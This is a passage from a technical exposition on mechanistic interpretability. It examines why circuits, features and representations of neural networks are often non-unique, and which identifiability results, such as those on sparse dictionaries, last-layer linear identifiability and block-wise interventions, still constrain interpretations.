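Mahale reports that a study by Bayat Makou and others found, in other cases, different circuits that do the same job. To check whether that was true here, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but this was barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance-level agreement).

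That result is weaker than it looks, partly because a third of the circuits had only ten connections. The smallest circuits answered only about 51% of prompts correctly, so they hardly explain the behaviour. Among the largest circuits, accuracy reached 95% and agreement 92%, yet kappa was close to zero. Two circuits with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 90.5% of prompts and have a kappa of exactly zero. Low kappa therefore shows that the circuits make different mistakes, but it is little evidence of whether they succeed in the same way. The study also covers only one model and one task.

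### Every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz studied how language models answer two-step questions. To say who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. The intervention works if the model then prefers "Simba" to "Scar". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, it worked for 28 of 32 such questions, while replacing 12 random neurons never worked.

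Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons. The smallest subset that changed the model's preferred answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original log-odds preference for the right answer was below 4, and in 4 of the 13 cases where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data.

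Several separate subsets of neurons could each reverse the preference simply because the neurons' effects add up. If each of the 12 neurons lowers the preference by 1 and the preference starts at 2.5, any three neurons reverse it, so the group can be split into four subsets that each work. If the preference starts at 7.5, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight drawn from 12 must overlap. The measured effects were fairly close to additive, so many of the alternative subsets may be different portions of one graded effect rather than separate mechanisms. On average, though, subsets had somewhat less effect than the sum of their neurons' individual effects, which suggests some redundancy.

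In another experiment, the conclusion depended on how Yavuz intervened. Setting 12 selected neurons in a small model to zero lowered its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because their activations barely varied between questions. The model needs these neurons to have roughly their usual values, but the experiment gives no evidence that they carry information about any particular city.

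### When several explanations can all be correct

One reply is that explanations serve different purposes and more than one can be right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly accepts this. It holds that no explanation is best for every purpose, but that there are objectively best ones once someone has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error.

Equivalent descriptions all meet that standard if they give the same answer to every question at issue. The two sets of three features on a circle both reconstruct every point, and one can convert either set's activations into the other's. Each correctly describes the plane. But an analyst who concluded that the network has three concepts at 0°, 120° and 240° would be wrong, because the data give no reason to prefer any particular angles.

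When a network has redundant parts, whether two analyses conflict depends on how strong their claims are. The claim that four neurons can change the answer is compatible with the same claim about four others. In the network with two pathways, unit A and unit B are each enough, so it would be false to call either one the mechanism. Mahale's early and late circuits could likewise both be real, provided each performs the task and neither analyst claims to have found the whole mechanism.

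The reply fails when two explanations predict different results for the same experiment, since at most one can be right. It is also provisional, because explanations that agree on every experiment so far may disagree on the next. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Until an experiment separates the explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all those that fit instead of picking one. Asking fewer questions can't shrink that set, because an explanation that answers every question correctly also answers any subset of them correctly.

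## What stays the same when the decoder changes

When several descriptions fit a network equally well, an analyst can still rely on what they have in common. For a tensor product representation, a short calculation identifies what the descriptions share.

### What the filler-role formula leaves open

Take a fitted formula, h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b, and write G for the sum of the grids. Now multiply every filler vector by an invertible matrix M and every role vector by an invertible matrix N. Each grid f ⊗ r becomes M(f ⊗ r)Nᵀ, so G becomes MGNᵀ. A new matrix W′ can undo both multiplications before applying W:

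W′(MGNᵀ) = W(M⁻¹ MGNᵀ (Nᵀ)⁻¹) = W(G)

Every predicted vector is the same as before, although the filler and role vectors have changed. Here are two such fits for the two-letter strings, starting with the vectors used earlier:

| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Filler A | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| Filler B | (0,1) | (1,−1) |
| First position | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Second position | (1,1) | (0,1) |
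| Grid for AB, row by row | (1,0), (1,1) | (1,1), (1,−1) |

To get from the second grid to the first, W′ adds the second column to the first, giving the rows (2,1) and (0,−1). It then takes half the sum and half the difference of these rows, giving (1,0) and (1,1). The role vectors are 45° apart in one fit and at right angles in the other, so the angle between them is not a fact about the network. Neither is the similarity of two filler vectors. Multiplication by M does preserve some relations, though. If C's vector lies halfway between A's and B's, it still does afterward.

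The contribution of a whole pair, W(f ⊗ r), also has no unique value when every input fills the same roles, because we can add a constant vector to all the contributions in one role and subtract it from b without changing the total. In the first fit, for example, we can move A's contributions into b, which makes b the grid for AA, with rows (2,1) and (0,0). A then contributes nothing in either position, and B in second position contributes the rows (−1,−1) and (1,1). Adding that to b gives (1,0) and (1,1), which is still the right grid for AB.

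Inputs of different lengths restrict this freedom. If roles are positions counted from the left, a constant added to the second position would have to be subtracted from b for two-letter strings but not for one-letter strings, which is impossible because b is the same for all strings. Bidirectional roles restore the freedom because each one occurs at only one string length. For example, the role "second, and third from the end" occurs only in four-letter strings.

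The effect of exchanging one filler for another in a given role doesn't change under any of this:

W′((Mf′ − Mf) ⊗ Nr) = W((f′ − f) ⊗ r)

A constant added to both contributions also cancels, so the two fits in the table give the same effect for changing the first letter from A to B. More generally, this effect is the difference between two predicted vectors, so it is the same in every description with the same predictions.

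The edits that McCoy and colleagues made to single constituents are therefore unaffected, because replacing one word with another uses only such differences. Moving a word to a new role needs more care. Turning "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer" means subtracting "clever" in one role and adding it in another, and the constants for the two roles might differ. If the fit covers both kinds of sentence, the constants must be equal, because the predicted vectors must be right for both.

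### When sparse features are unique

Sparse codes have stronger guarantees. Suppose each vector is y = Da, where the dictionary D has m columns, one per feature, and at most k entries of a are non-zero. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that two different choices of a, each with at most k non-zero entries, never give the same y. They prove that, with enough suitable samples, any other m-column dictionary that reconstructs every sample exactly from at most k features must contain the same directions, though their order and scale can differ.

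When k = 1, each sample lies along a single column of D, so the other dictionary needs a column along the same line. Since no two columns of D are parallel, each one matches a different column of the other dictionary. For larger k, the samples that share a set of k features fill a k-dimensional subspace, and the proof uses the intersections of these subspaces to identify the individual columns.

The assumption about D can fail when features are crowded. Three features 120° apart in a plane satisfy it for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because the sum of the first two is minus the third.

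SAEs are far from meeting the theorem's other conditions. If the non-zero entries are random, k + 1 samples for every possible set of k features are enough. With ten features used two at a time, that is 3 × 45 = 135 samples. With 16,384 features used 32 at a time, as in one of the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, it is about 10¹⁰¹. Fewer may be enough, since the theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary. But the theorem also requires perfect reconstruction, and that SAE's reconstruction was only approximate.

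The guarantee also holds only for a fixed m and k. If "black", "cat" and their sum are the only vectors that occur, two features used up to two at a time rebuild them perfectly, and so do three features used one at a time. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between these dictionaries.

When the conditions hold, the activations are more robust than the directions. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a random matrix compressed each small patch of a natural image to half as many numbers. The dictionary learned from the compressed patches looked like noise, but the activations matched those learned from the full images. Correlating these activations with the original patches recovered the familiar edge-like features.

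### When two models must agree up to a linear map

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) remarks that deep learning had few such guarantees. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved one for the last layer of many networks, including language models. There the decoder is the network's own output layer. It has a vector g(y) for each possible next token y, and the probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the last layer's vector for the text x. The log-odds between two tokens are then

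log p(y₁|x) − log p(y₂|x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x)

Suppose f(x) has two entries. The log-odds for two pairs of tokens give two linear equations in f(x), which determine f(x) if they are independent. A second model with the same probabilities has the same log-odds but its own token vectors, so each model's f(x) is an invertible linear function of the other's. The same argument works for any number of entries, as long as enough pairs of tokens have linearly independent vector differences.

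Linear maps preserve equations such as AA + BB = AB + BA. So if one model's last layer holds the slot code, another model with identical probabilities can't hold the mixed code there. A linear probe that works on one model also has an exact counterpart for the other. But lengths, angles and the meanings of single coordinates can differ.

The condition on token vectors is plausible for language models, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer entries per vector. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop this condition and also allow the two models to have vectors of different sizes. The linear relation then holds only for the part of f(x) that affects the probabilities. That part has the same number of dimensions in every model with those probabilities, but the rest can be distorted arbitrarily. So the vector from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the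 one from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model and not in an equivalent one. Other linear properties, such as whether a linear probe can predict the model's own yes-or-no answer to a question about a text, hold in all equivalent models or in none, provided they depend only on the part of f(x) that affects the probabilities.

A bigger problem is that the theorem requires identical probabilities, which separately trained models almost never have. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that near-identical probabilities are not enough. Their construction also works in a plane. Suppose four kinds of text each have one correct next token, and their vectors point north, east, south and west, each in the same direction as its token's vector. A second model swaps north and east, for both texts and tokens. Lengthening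 the token vectors makes both models almost certain of the correct token, so the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. But the texts that pointed north and south in the first model point east and south in the second. Linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, so no linear map can turn the first model's text vectors into the second's. The researchers also found image classifiers with similar accuracy and clearly dissimilar representations, apparently for a related reason.

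Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, repaired part of the guarantee. If two models' logits (the scores f(x) · g(y), shifted to average zero) are close, their last layers must be close to linearly related. The measure that training normally uses, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, controls the logits only if no probability falls below some minimum τ:

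(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL divergence

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.01 would allow a squared distance of over 200,000. This matters when training a student network to imitate a teacher. On an image dataset, linear probes could still recover the teacher's linearly readable attributes from students trained to match its logits, but they did very badly on students trained to minimise KL divergence.

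All these results concern the last layer. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the models' last layers were much more strongly related to each other than three earlier layers were. Most of the claims about language models in the previous sections concern earlier layers, where the theorem doesn't prevent two equivalent models from using codes as different as the slot code and the mixed code.

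### Blocks instead of single coordinates

Groups of coordinates might have a fixed meaning even where single coordinates don't. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider a representation divided into blocks, where an analyst computes each concept from one block and intervenes by replacing a whole block. They ask which changes of coordinates preserve every such account of the network, so that each concept still depends on one group of coordinates and setting the concept still means setting that group to fixed values.

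The safe changes are provably exactly those that transform each block separately, by any invertible function, linear or nonlinear, and then perhaps rearrange the coordinates. The analyst has to keep track of where each block went. Even a linear map can do harm if it mixes blocks.

Their example of an unsafe change turns the slot code into the mixed code, with each coordinate as its own block. In the slot code, setting the first coordinate to 0 makes the first letter A. In the mixed code, the first letter is A when the two coordinates are equal, so making it A means copying the second coordinate into the first. The value to set is therefore no longer fixed, and the first letter depends on both blocks.

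An unsafe change can leave a particular account intact. Suppose one block holds two bits, and its concept is whether they differ. Flipping both bits whenever a bit in the other block is 1 mixes the blocks but never changes whether the two bits differ. The proof that every unsafe change breaks some account avoids such cancellations by using an account that keeps each block's complete value.

For the days of the week, the natural block is the plane that contains the circle. Two analysts may choose different axes for this plane, but replacing the whole point in it means the same thing to both, while changing one coordinate at a time doesn't. This helps only if they agree on the plane. The theorem assumes the blocks, the concepts and a perfect match between them, and doesn't show how to find them.

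Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea in a small, artificial setting. They trained eleven autoencoders on data from two pairs of factors, using an architecture that suited the data. Five, including the one they used as a reference, reconstructed the data well enough to keep. An edit worked out in the reference model also had nearly the intended effect in the other four, with errors of at most 1.2% of the variance. It is not yet known whether language models contain blocks that separate analyses would recover in this way.

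### Comparing interpretations nobody has written down

Even if no description of a network is unique, one can still ask whether two networks work the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This avoids having to pick a best description of either network.

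It is impossible to list all the implementations, so the method samples them by altering the parts of each network that its behaviour doesn't depend on. It then checks whether two variants of the same network have more similar representations than variants of different networks. If the two networks work alike, this should happen about half the time, giving a score of 1. If a network always resembles its own variants more than the other network's, the score is 0.

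The first test used networks whose algorithms were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two looked for duplicates, and each had 100 implementations. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting algorithm with a duplicate-finding one averaged 0.01. On the task of completing "John gave the drink to", scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier reports that the families use different circuits.

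For the language models, though, the method took its list of unimportant parts from those earlier studies. Mahale's results suggest that another circuit search could easily have given a different list.

The method also needs a fixed level of detail. Sun and Toneva show that if two networks need only match at *some* level, any two with the same outputs count as equivalent. At the coarsest level, each is a single step from input to answer, so a network that sorts and one that looks for duplicates are identical. At a finer level, one can build a third network that runs both algorithms side by side and averages their answers, and each algorithm then correctly describes part of it. If each network has a spare variable that affects nothing, one can encode all of the other network's internal variables in it, much as Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps do. To say that the two networks differ, one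 has to specify which intermediate results count, such as the sorted list.

### What similarity scores ignore

Sun and Toneva measure similarity by how well a linear map predicts one network's representations from the other's. They say they chose linear maps partly because these are easy to compute, and that their theory doesn't require them. Any similarity score involves a choice like this, because it has to treat some changes as irrelevant.

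Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Roeder and colleagues used, finds pairs of weighted sums, one from each representation, that correlate as strongly as possible. These correlations don't change when an invertible linear map is applied to either representation. When all four strings are equally common, CCA finds a perfect correlation between the slot code and the mixed code for the second letter and zero correlation between the remaining coordinates, so the average is ½. A score unchanged by any invertible function would treat the two codes as identical. A score unchanged only by rotations would distinguish the slot code from a copy with its first coordinate multiplied by ten, but CCA would not.

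Roeder and colleagues also discarded the lowest-variance directions before comparing models, because noise in those directions can produce false correlations. This is sensible, but it would hide a feature that a network uses but represents with little variance.

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) propose that a similarity score should ignore exactly those changes that leave the model's output probabilities the same. For the last layer, these are invertible linear maps, so CCA is a reasonable score there. At earlier layers, the later layers could also compensate for non-linear changes, so a score that followed this rule would ignore almost everything that distinguishes one code from another.

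### One claim rewritten

Consider the claim "this layer represents the subject of the sentence". Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions they have in mind, and which alternatives their evidence can't tell apart. A version of the claim about decoding might specify the following, with thresholds that the analyst sets in advance:

| Choice | What the claim specifies |
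|---|---|
| Parts | Which of 50 nouns is the subject, in sentences such as "The doctor helped the lawyer" |
| Function class | Weighted sums of the entries of the layer's vector at the period, plus a constant |
| Test | At least 95% correct on combinations of words that the decoder was not trained on |
| Baselines | The best such decoder for an untrained copy of the network, and one that knows only which words occur |

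The test sentences should come in pairs that exchange the two nouns. A decoder that used only which words occurred would give the same answer for both sentences in a pair, so it could get at most half of the sentences right. Some sentences should also put another noun before the subject, as in "Near the lawyer, the doctor slept". Otherwise the decoder may be finding the first noun rather than the subject. This is a real possibility because McCoy and colleagues found that periods seem to store mainly word order.

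This version of the claim is that at least one decoder in the class succeeds. It remains true if we apply any invertible linear map to the layer, because the weights can change to compensate, but it might not if the class also limited the size of the weights. Not every decoder in the class succeeds, since one with all its weights at zero recovers nothing. The claim also doesn't show that the network uses the information about the subject. Showing that would require an intervention.

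A different version does hold for every decoder in the class. Let h(s, v, o) be the layer's vector for a sentence with subject s, verb v and object o. The claim is that changing the subject always adds the same vector d, whatever the verb and object:

h(s′, v, o) − h(s, v, o) = d(s, s′)

If changing the subject from s to s′ shifts the representation h by the same vector d(s, s′) in every sentence, then it changes the output of any decoder w · h + c by exactly w · d(s, s′). If the shift differs from d(s, s′) by a distance of at most ε, the change in output differs from w · d(s, s′) by at most ε times the length of w. Applying an invertible linear map M to the representations replaces d with Md, so the shift is still the same in every sentence. The claim does not depend on how an analyst divides the vector into fillers and roles, because d is a difference between whole vectors.

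The equation alone doesn't show that the layer represents the subject. It would hold if the layer ignored the subject, with d = 0, or if it just summed the word vectors. The version about decoding is also needed, because it rules out both cases. The equation applies only to this class of decoders. In the slot code, changing the first letter from A to B always adds (1,0), but the non-linear readout |x₁ − x₂| rises by 1 if the second letter is A and falls by 1 if it is B.
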